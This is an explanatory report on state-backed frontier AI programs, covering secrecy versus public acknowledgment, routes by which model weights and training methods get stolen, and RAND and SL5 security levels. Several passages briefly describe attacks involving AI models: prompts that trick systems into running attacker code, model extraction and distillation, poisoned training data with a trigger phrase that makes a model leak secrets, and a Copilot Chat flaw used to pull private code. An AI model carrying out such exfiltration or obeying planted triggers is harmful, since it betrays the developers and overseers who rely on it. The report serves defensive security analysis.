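# Model Weight Security and Public Visibility in State-Backed Frontier AI

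## What a state AI program might hide, and what a pledge against secrecy promises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Private companies do most of that work, but governments buy their systems, increasingly help build them, and have begun to debate whether to build their own. A government that does so will have something worth stealing, because a trained AI model is a computer file, and a rival that copies it gets the model without paying to train it. States usually protect military technology through secrecy, but a rival that suspects a hidden AI program may race harder, or may attack before the program succeeds. The question is therefore whether a state can secure its models and methods while openly admitting that it is building frontier AI.

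### What a frontier program consists of

A frontier program needs computing sites, staff, money, training data and know-how, and it produces model weights. Weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, a very large mathematical function, and training sets their values. Engineers first have the network predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Later rounds use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on increasingly hard problems. Anyone who copies the final weights and has enough computing power can run the model.

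Computing power is the hardest part of a state AI program to hide. The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that a handful of firms dominate the making of specialized chips, and that a large training site requires visible construction and a lot of electricity. Control of a site is easier to disguise than the site itself, because one country can operate a data center on another's soil. Outsiders also have trouble verifying what the chips inside are computing.

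Spending also leaves traces in budgets and contracts. Training data is harder to see because developers collect far more of it than people could carefully review, and many treat the selection as a trade secret. Algorithmic insights, which some writers call algorithmic secrets, are the techniques and know-how that make AI training or use more effective. A program with better insights gets a stronger model from the same chips. No single file contains these insights, and researchers carry many of them in their heads, so a program can lose them when an employee changes jobs.

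The parts of a state AI program differ greatly in how easily they can be kept secret. A data center covers acres and stays in one place, while model weights fit on storage devices and an insight may be short enough to explain in a conversation.

### From contracts to a government laboratory

A state-backed program is frontier AI development that a government runs, funds or directs, whether in its own laboratories or through companies. Where the government is least involved, it is little more than a customer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, cites Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of US$200 million. Brundage expects companies to stay in the lead, with the state providing security assistance and subsidies and speeding up data center construction. Government agencies would then have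 their own frontier systems, mostly obtained from companies.

A more involved government can direct companies without owning them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how this might work under the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the executive compel firms to accept national defense contracts. It also lets the president control how suppliers distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. A president who used both powers could direct so much of the country's compute to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though the companies would formally remain private. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The option with the greatest state involvement is a single project under direct government control, which the paper examines without taking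 a position on whether it is likely or desirable.

Whether a company counts as "state-backed" depends partly on how rival governments see it. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government may see itself as only a company's customer while another government counts that company as part of a national program.

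The best-known official call for a larger state role came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress, in the first of its ten key recommendations, to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and money to pay for them. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill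 first. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

The recommendation's two measures amount to public money and priority orders for private companies. It contains no instruction to hide anything, although its analogy with the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, suggests a secret laboratory. If Congress set up a program by public statute, the public would know from the first day that it existed, however much of its work was classified. Two months after the recommendation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, used the same analogy. Its *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

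A June 2026 proposal comes closer to the secret laboratory. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which the North Carolina congressman Harrigan (2026) proposed for the annual defense bill, would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, but would not start one. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, physical and cyber security, and counterintelligence. The Pentagon would also prepare strategies to protect weights and "core insights" from well-resourced states, and would consider borrowing from the rules for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information.

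In 2026 the United States set up a body to coordinate the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI. On October 4 President Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead this "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

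The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, 2026. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar trouble. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules. None of these announced tasks involves building a model, so the Force is evidence of closer supervision rather than of a government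 project. It is also an ordinary example of openness about existence, because the public knows its leaders, its reporting line and its deadline even though an intelligence chief runs it.

### State direction in China

Much less is public about how far the Chinese state directs frontier AI. The broad industrial policy is public. The USCC describes heavy subsidies for chosen industries, including AI, and a Communist Party that has tightened its hold on the economy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported from a series of expert panels that China currently puts more weight than American companies do on spreading AI through existing industries, under a strategy called "AI Plus", while American companies emphasize frontier breakthroughs. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, calls the Chinese AI enterprise "more centrally controlled"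 than the American one. He also thinks Beijing might be content to follow closely, letting Americans reach AGI first and relying on espionage to get the results.

None of this establishes whether there is a Chinese Manhattan Project. The US$200 billion Chinese crash program in RAND's *Infinite Potential* was invented for a policy exercise, in which players read fictional intelligence reports of a plan to reach AGI within 12 months. Opening the exercise with intelligence reports rather than an announcement in Beijing is realistic enough, since governments on both sides have to plan for undeclared programs that the other might be running.

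### Existence, capability and method

People who call an AI program "secret" may mean that the state hides the program's existence, what its systems can do, or how they are made. Much of the disagreement about secrecy in AI comes from confusing these three meanings.

A government can hide an AI program's existence by passing off its training center as a commercial data center, or by renting computing power abroad through a front company. It can hide capability by announcing the center and its purpose but saying nothing about a new model that can break into foreign power grids. It can hide method by publishing the model's test results while withholding the training recipe, the data and the network design. Guarding the weights belongs in the same category as hiding method, since it keeps rivals from using the model but need not mislead anyone about whether the model exists or how good it is.

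American law already has tools for each of these. Classification restricts information to vetted people and punishes disclosure. Compartmentalization divides classified information so that each person knows only what their job requires. The government discloses the existence of an acknowledged classified program but not its details, and hides even the existence of an unacknowledged one. Patell and Guest expect that the Pentagon might place weapons derived from advanced AI in Special Access Programs, which protect especially sensitive technology. For the most restricted of these, called "waived" programs, the secretary of defense can limit reporting to a few leaders and senior staff of the relevant congressional committees.

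A state can be open about some parts of its AI program and secretive about others. In her essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can see benchmark scores, the scale of training and other signs of capability, "even if full architectures or training data remain proprietary". A program's existence is then public, its capability is partly visible, and its methods are secret. Kreps wants this arrangement because she believes that uncertainty about rivals, more than the power of their technology, leads states to miscalculate. She concedes that AI has nothing as easy to count as missiles. Capability is therefore the difficult case, because a state can honestly declare its program, show visitors the building, and still surprise everyone with what its next model does.

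Mueller is less confident that openness carries little risk. Hiding a facility helps protect it from attack, but transparency about it can calm a rival that might otherwise be tempted to attack. Information that reassures a rival may also help it attack or catch up. This is the transparency–security trade-off, and its severity depends on what the state discloses. A detailed technical report could reveal a lot about how to train a model, whereas the name of a program's director reveals very little.

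### The non-secrecy pledge

A non-secrecy pledge is a state's public promise not to hide the existence of any frontier AI program it runs. The state would have to acknowledge each program, and could be expected to say who runs it and what it is for. It would not have to publish weights or explain its training methods. Depending on the pledge's wording, it might have to disclose the programs' capabilities.

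No state appears to have made such a pledge as of December 2026, though a similar promise might have gone unnoticed in some diplomatic text. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is a voluntary commitment by companies, not states, to police their own AI development.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how states might restrict dangerous AI, recommends early agreements to avoid secrecy. Some of the arrangements it considers rely on deterrence, in which each power holds back because the others would sabotage a project that went too far. The others must know about a project to do this, and without some agreement "countries may not be able to trust each other" not to have secret ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a more modest step, in which states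 track their AI hardware and research and make limited declarations about them. These declarations would reveal more about the size of a program than a bare non-secrecy pledge, but they are a similar kind of commitment.

Other countries have some reason to believe a public pledge against secrecy, because breaking it would damage the state's reputation at home and abroad. Patell and Guest discuss such commitments as "tying hands", a term from international relations for signals that harm the state only if it breaks its word. They focus on a harder promise, not to use overwhelming AI power against other countries, and doubt that reputation alone could secure it, since a state with that much power might stop caring what others think. A non-secrecy pledge is easier to believe in one respect, because it binds the state during the years of development, when other countries can still punish it if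 it is caught breaking the pledge.

A pledge against secrecy is hard to verify because it promises that something does not exist. Patell and Guest distinguish the claim that a rival's known AI systems are harmless from the claim that it has no unknown ones. Both are difficult to verify, and the pledge depends entirely on the second. Checking it might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the country to rule out a hidden data center. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a secret site would become much less likely if the major powers began recording the location of all AI chips. Without some check of that kind, a state's signature would not show whether it meant to comply.

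### The case for classification, and the reply

Advocates of a classified program, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for one in 2024, start from how capable the likely thieves are. Brundage wrote in September 2025 that frontier companies were "far from ready" to stop sophisticated state attackers, citing a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. A classified program would bring vetted staff, compartmentalized knowledge, and prison for those who leak. It could also hide facilities from anyone planning sabotage. On this view, a public announcement helps foreign intelligence services choose which sites to target and whom to recruit, and a state that believes AI will decide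 the balance of power has no reason to help them.

Critics of this secrecy accept that theft is a danger but question how much of the secrecy helps prevent it. Vetting, guarded buildings and locked-up weights all work in a publicly known program. Hiding the program's existence adds little protection if its chips, construction and electricity use reveal it anyway, and it frightens rivals, who must guess at what is hidden. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that secretive, centralized development of AGI would also do harm at home by concentrating power in few hands and feeding public suspicion of AI. These critics would have the state announce that the program exists, who is responsible for it and what it is for, while keeping the models and methods under guard.

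## How model weights are stolen and what protects them

Critics of secrecy say that vetting, guarded buildings and locked-up weights protect a publicly known program as well as a hidden one. Whether they are right depends on how thieves get at the weights. The standard account is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It concentrates on weights because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, reportedly US$78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly US$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the network's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

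### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. Four of these cover ordinary hacking. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run code on the developer's machines. The most prized flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about, but attackers can also use old ones. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's maker had fixed it. An attacker can also steal or guess an employee's login, or break the system that checks logins. Sometimes an attacker can bypass the main defenses, for example by finding a forgotten spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

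A fifth category, specific to AI, includes flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that trick a system into running an attacker's code, and two ways of copying a model without accessing its weight file. In model extraction, the attacker works out the weights, or some of them, from the model's answers to many queries. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate those answers. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how well the AI-specific methods would work.

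The other four categories go beyond ordinary hacking. Attackers can get data out of isolated networks with infected USB drives, or by picking up the faint radio signals, sounds and power fluctuations that computers give off. They can enter buildings, and RAND's list of physical methods ranges from a US$180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device to armed break-ins and military takeover. They can tamper with equipment or software before the developer receives it. They can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own candidate hired.

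Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, because any one of them can be enough to steal the weights. A company with flawless software can still lose its model to a bribed engineer. RAND therefore based its security levels on classes of attacker. It defined five, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and for each a level of security that should stop it.

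| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard cloud security, encryption, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights, two independent layers of defense |
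| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year | Separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, eight independent layers |

A security layer counts as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. Defending against a capable state requires more layers because the state may have several zero-days at once.

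The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

### Thefts, leaks and the state of company security

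As of December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The best-known leaks came through people with legitimate access. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's Llama online after the company had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4's performance had leaked, and blamed a customer's employee. RAND considers at least one of the models, and perhaps both, to have been among the best at the time, and neither leak could be undone.

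Criminals reached some model weights in October 2026, though apparently not those of a frontier model. Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies, told customers of its second breach in weeks (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The intruders got in through a cloud provider that hosted the startup's development machines (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). The company's updated notice lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the exposed data (杨, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026). *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data. The gang wanted access tokens to resell, so the weights may have been a by-product. The case shows that a weakness at a supplier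 can expose a developer's weights to attackers far less capable than a state.

Two other incidents in 2026 involved the use of models rather than the theft of their weights. In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, according to Fortune (2026). David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told the magazine that thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access and that a leak was therefore almost inevitable. In September, three American security agencies warned that six firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation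 Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which requires only the outputs that the developer sells.

Leading companies have not reached SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), drew on advice from security specialists, including OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. Their companies would have little need for such a plan if they already had SL5. It is harder to tell whether the leaders have reached SL3 or SL4, because they do not publish the details an outsider would need to check. In September 2025, Brundage judged that they were far from ready for sophisticated state attackers, which is consistent with the gaps the draft describes. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Sella Nevo,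 who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to close those gaps.

### The isolated network

The SL5 Standard is a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the main American catalog of security controls. Version 0.1, dated March 2026 and released in May, covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to US$1 billion.

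Its network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Smaller zones within it, called Weight Enclaves, hold the protected models and the machines that train and run them. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models doing research run their experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network, where the rules are looser.

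Each enclave must fit inside one building. The wider network can link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several data centers, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem. A speculative workaround is to carry each day's updates between sites on drives.

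An air gap of this kind prevents the developer from selling the model to the public over the internet. The draft argues that this restriction is acceptable because the most valuable use of such a model will probably be the developer's own automated AI research. A government program would find the restriction easier to accept because it does not need revenue from customers.

### Limits on outgoing data

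The enclave's last defense is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. It works because weights are very large compared with most of what a model produces. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes, and a night guard could miss the theft entirely. At one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 11.6 days, giving the security team more than a week to notice.

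RAND suggested much tighter limits. At SL4, outgoing connections might carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes could leave the isolated network per month by any means.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 116 days |
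| 50 gigabytes per month (SL5) | 20 months | 16.7 years |
| 5 percent of the weights per year (SL4) | 20 years | 20 years |

For a one-terabyte model, the SL4 limit is stricter than the SL5 limit, but it covers only continuous connections such as network cables. The SL5 limit also covers discs and paper that people carry out, and an SL5 site has to meet the SL4 requirements as well. RAND offered 5 percent only as an example and called for more research on the right figure. Under the SL5 Standard, each organization sets its own.

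Thieves can shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model somewhat worse, but the file is a quarter of the size and takes less than three days to steal at one megabyte per second. They can also use several connections at once, which is why RAND's limit applies to the total across all of them.

The limits also restrict the developer, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether they were worth it. English text takes about four bytes per token, the word fragment that language models produce. One megabyte per second is therefore about 250,000 tokens per second, enough for some 5,000 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. Five percent of a terabyte per year is only about 400 tokens per second, enough for eight such people. A research program could work within that limit, particularly if it follows the draft's advice to process results inside the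 enclave and send out only the conclusions, but a company with millions of customers would need an enormous number of separate installations.

Such limits would hardly slow the theft of training methods, for which RAND has a separate scale, the insight security levels.

### Buildings, chips, staff and suppliers

The SL5 Standard's building requirements draw on the rules for American facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Anything connected to the protected network sits in a "Red Zone", an enclosed space with no wireless devices and, as far as safety codes allow, no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Shielding blocks stray radio signals that spies can use to reconstruct data, a problem known as TEMPEST. The racks that hold protected models need their own shielding, which must cut signal power by 100 decibels, a factor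 of ten billion.

A computer has to decrypt data to use it, so an attacker who controls the host machine around an unprotected AI chip could read the weights from the chip's memory. The draft requires chips to block the host from that memory, encrypt whatever they send to each other, refuse unsigned code, and resist physical tampering. Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the host's main processor, and Nvidia does not promise protection against physical attack. Commercial chips also have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining several individually allowed operations into a sequence that leaks the weights.

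Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the top two levels also require interviews with employees and their references. Only top-level staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the top level accept restrictions on later jobs. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, so these rules matter as much as the encryption.

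The supply chain rules require a list of all suppliers and repeated checks on them. Subcontractors must meet the same terms. Engineers inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before use. The draft also treats training data as part of the supply chain, since an attacker could plant text in it that makes a model misbehave later. Incoming data stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

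### What has to start early, and where government comes in

A developer cannot add most of these measures quickly. Shielding has to go into a building during construction. Security features have to go into a chip before its design reaches the factory, so AI companies must negotiate with chipmakers years before delivery. Setting up a vetting office and investigating people also takes time. The Task Force wants companies to begin now so that they can switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to.

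Of the protections in the draft, vetting most clearly shows the limits of what a company can do alone. Private investigators may use only records legally open to them, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from government agencies or new legal powers. It leaves open whether private vetting could be enough against this kind of attacker.

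Government could also help with equipment. Its agencies and contractors can buy encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the one in the draft. They can also use the Trusted Foundry program for access to vetted chip suppliers. Inspection is another gap because the draft has a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the authors are unsure how much assurance that provides.

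A state-backed program would have much of this help from the start, including security clearances, which have legal force, unlike a company's questionnaire. None of this help requires the program to be secret. The companies that build American warplanes, for example, are well known, and their employees hold clearances and work in shielded rooms.

### Does the protection survive publicity?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus, as long as the key remains secret. Cryptographers have long used this rule to decide what a system should keep secret. Many people have to know a system's design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, whereas an operator can change a key in minutes. Outsiders also can't check a secret design for flaws. RAND's examples of broken encryption include a code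 whose secrecy hid a backdoor for years. RAND therefore recommends well-known, widely used encryption even at SL5.

Kerckhoffs's principle sets a stricter standard than a public program needs to meet. It requires a system to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key, while a public announcement might reveal only that the program exists and who runs it. Any security measure that meets the standard will therefore still work after the announcement, as will some measures that do not meet it.

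The network measures still work when attackers know about them. A cable that carries one megabyte per second carries no more after an attacker learns of the limit. Encryption, signed software and chips that lock out their host also keep working, because they depend on secret keys. Shielded walls and interlocking doors work against an attacker who knows they are there, although a floor plan would help an intruder.

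Monitoring, by contrast, depends partly on surprise. At SL3, RAND suggests "honeypots", such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, and says most employees should not know where they are. At SL4, it suggests that the developer treat details of the weight security system as sensitive. A honeypot fails Kerckhoffs's test, since a thief who recognizes it will leave it alone, but it still works in a publicly known program as long as its location isn't published. The same applies to guard schedules and alarm settings.

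Publicity could still increase the danger by attracting more attempts. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of operations. If attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 2 percent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 18 percent. A program that nobody has heard of might face fewer attempts, so the same defenses would hold for longer.

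Announcing a frontier AI program will draw criminals and activists, but an SL5 site should stop them. The states capable of defeating SL5 already have strong reasons to look for a rival's program, and a large AI data center is hard to hide from them. Keeping the program's existence secret therefore mainly reduces attempts by the attackers least likely to succeed, unless it also deceives the major intelligence services.

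The case for secrecy is stronger for suppliers and staff. Top-level state operations are tailored to their target, and a spy agency that knows which factory makes a program's cooling equipment can tamper with the equipment before delivery. The classic example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the attackers reportedly got in through hacked suppliers and a human agent. They could not have planned this if they had not known about the plant or the firms that served it. Staff are exposed in a similar way, because a developer cannot make an engineer's debts or relatives abroad secret again the way it can replace a stolen key. The SL5 Standard includes measures such as escorts, the two-person rule and equipment checks, which make an attack harder but leave the target in place.

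A state can keep most of this cover even if it acknowledges the program. It can announce the program's director and purpose while withholding the list of suppliers and the names of the people who can copy the weights. It might also keep some buildings' addresses secret, though this is unlikely to work for the largest ones. The protection will be incomplete in any case, because there are few leading AI researchers and many are already well known from their published work.

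Hiding a program's existence gives its weights further protection, but that protection is easily lost. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an accidental data leak in March 2026 revealed that Anthropic was testing a model more capable than any it had released, and that the company then confirmed it. From that day the security of the weights depended entirely on the company's other defenses. A state that hides a program has to build those defenses to the same standard as one that announces it, because a single mistake can reveal the hidden program.

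## Why training methods are harder to keep secret than weights

The strongest defenses for model weights work because the weights are a very large file that a developer can keep in one place. Training methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some are short enough to explain in one conversation. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the know-how for building its next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the protection of training methods.

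They count three kinds of know-how as algorithmic insights. The first kind improves training, and includes the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the discovery that developers had often built models too large for the amount of data they trained them on. The second kind improves a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers it toward the ones they prefer. The third kind makes finished models cheaper to run or better at their tasks. The definition excludes weights, raw data and public knowledge.

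The evidence comes mainly from security professionals. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten through written worksheets. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at greater length and searched the literature for past thefts and for research on the value of algorithmic advances. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and how well defenders could counter them. The researchers used these judgments to calculate "gap scores", which compare attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of defenses, and used the scores to find draft security levels that were too weak or too strict.

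These scores summarize opinions and do not measure how often each kind of theft happens. The panel also leaned heavily toward security, with three specialists in human espionage but only one AI researcher, so the study is a better guide to how insights leak than to how long they stay valuable.

### Why a small idea gets out

The study lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier list for weights and six apply specifically to insights. Two of the six involve people. Former employees take knowledge with them, and spies use "elicitation", steering a friendly conversation so that a researcher reveals more than they realize. Three involve watching or listening from outside the building, through devices planted inside, or over someone's shoulder. The last is poisoned training data, which could make a developer's own model copy secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a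 trigger phrase.

Surveillance of this kind has a long record. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a wooden plaque of the Great Seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. In 2014 researchers at MIT recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of chips, vibrating in the sound waves. Neither technique would be much help in stealing a terabyte of weights, but a recorded conversation about a training method might be all that a rival needs.

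Limits on outgoing data are the last line of defense for weights, but they do almost nothing to protect training methods. At a connection limit that would make a one-terabyte weight file take 20 years to transfer, a page of text would take about two seconds and a training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code around 20 minutes.

Some insights are still much easier to guard than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that matter:

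- **Size.** One person can memorize a few lines of pseudocode, but not a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines.
- **Access.** An insight that only a small team uses is safer than one that engineers across the company need.
- **Location.** A secret in a researcher's head calls for different defenses from one in a document or a code repository.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some methods from a model's behavior, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

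Two further properties affect how much a thief would want the insight: how easily it transfers to other models, and how long it stays useful. The study found no strong link between an insight's value and the ease of defending it. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, so nobody had to steal it.)

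The experts considered stealing secrets through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest, which is a single amateur with several days and up to US$1,000 to spend. Recruiting a spy takes money and patience, but much of what worried the experts takes neither. Employees may say too much in a conference talk, move to a competitor without realizing that something they know is a secret, or leave a password where outsiders can find it. Such attacks rely on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. These mistakes are more likely in AI research because its culture values open discussion and researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. An employee can reveal an entire training insight in conversation, but talking can at most help a thief gain access to weights.

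AI tools can also leak training methods. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could exploit a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from private repositories.

### What the insight security levels demand

Each insight security level (ISL) should stop the same class of attacker as the matching security level (SL) for weights. ISLs build on RAND's measures for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them. A developer may still choose different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

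| Level | Added controls on information | Added controls on people |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test copies of AI systems, intrusion detection | None specific to insights |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, encrypted disks | Security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, labels that restrict where files can go | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, no personal devices for research |
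| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, traceable copies | Strict travel policies, reporting of relationships, review of publications and social media |
| ISL5 | Physically separate facilities and suppliers for different compartments | Security clearances, no remote work, on-site living quarters, nobody in two top compartments |

The study illustrates the levels with an invented company whose training team found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, the head of the training team sends her a summary, because she does not need the recipe itself. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel and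 triggers an alert, because nobody has sent material between those two compartments before. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, a security officer checks the answer, and it reaches her on a storage device at a designated handoff point.

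Each successive level would reduce what a spy in Dr. Chen's position could learn, but it would also reduce what Dr. Chen could learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation is especially hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. They think many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and that ISL3 resembles what defense contractors do today. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how an organization works and might require government help.

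Some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The two sides largely agreed that there was a real need for security and that some strict measures would hurt productivity, but they disagreed about whether a given company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

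### What a stolen method is worth

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief without them could sell it. But a method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. A rival that had learned how RLHF worked before its inventors published it could have made each of its later language models easier to use. The need for chips and engineers gives a state-backed program limited protection, because the most worrying thief is another state that already has them.

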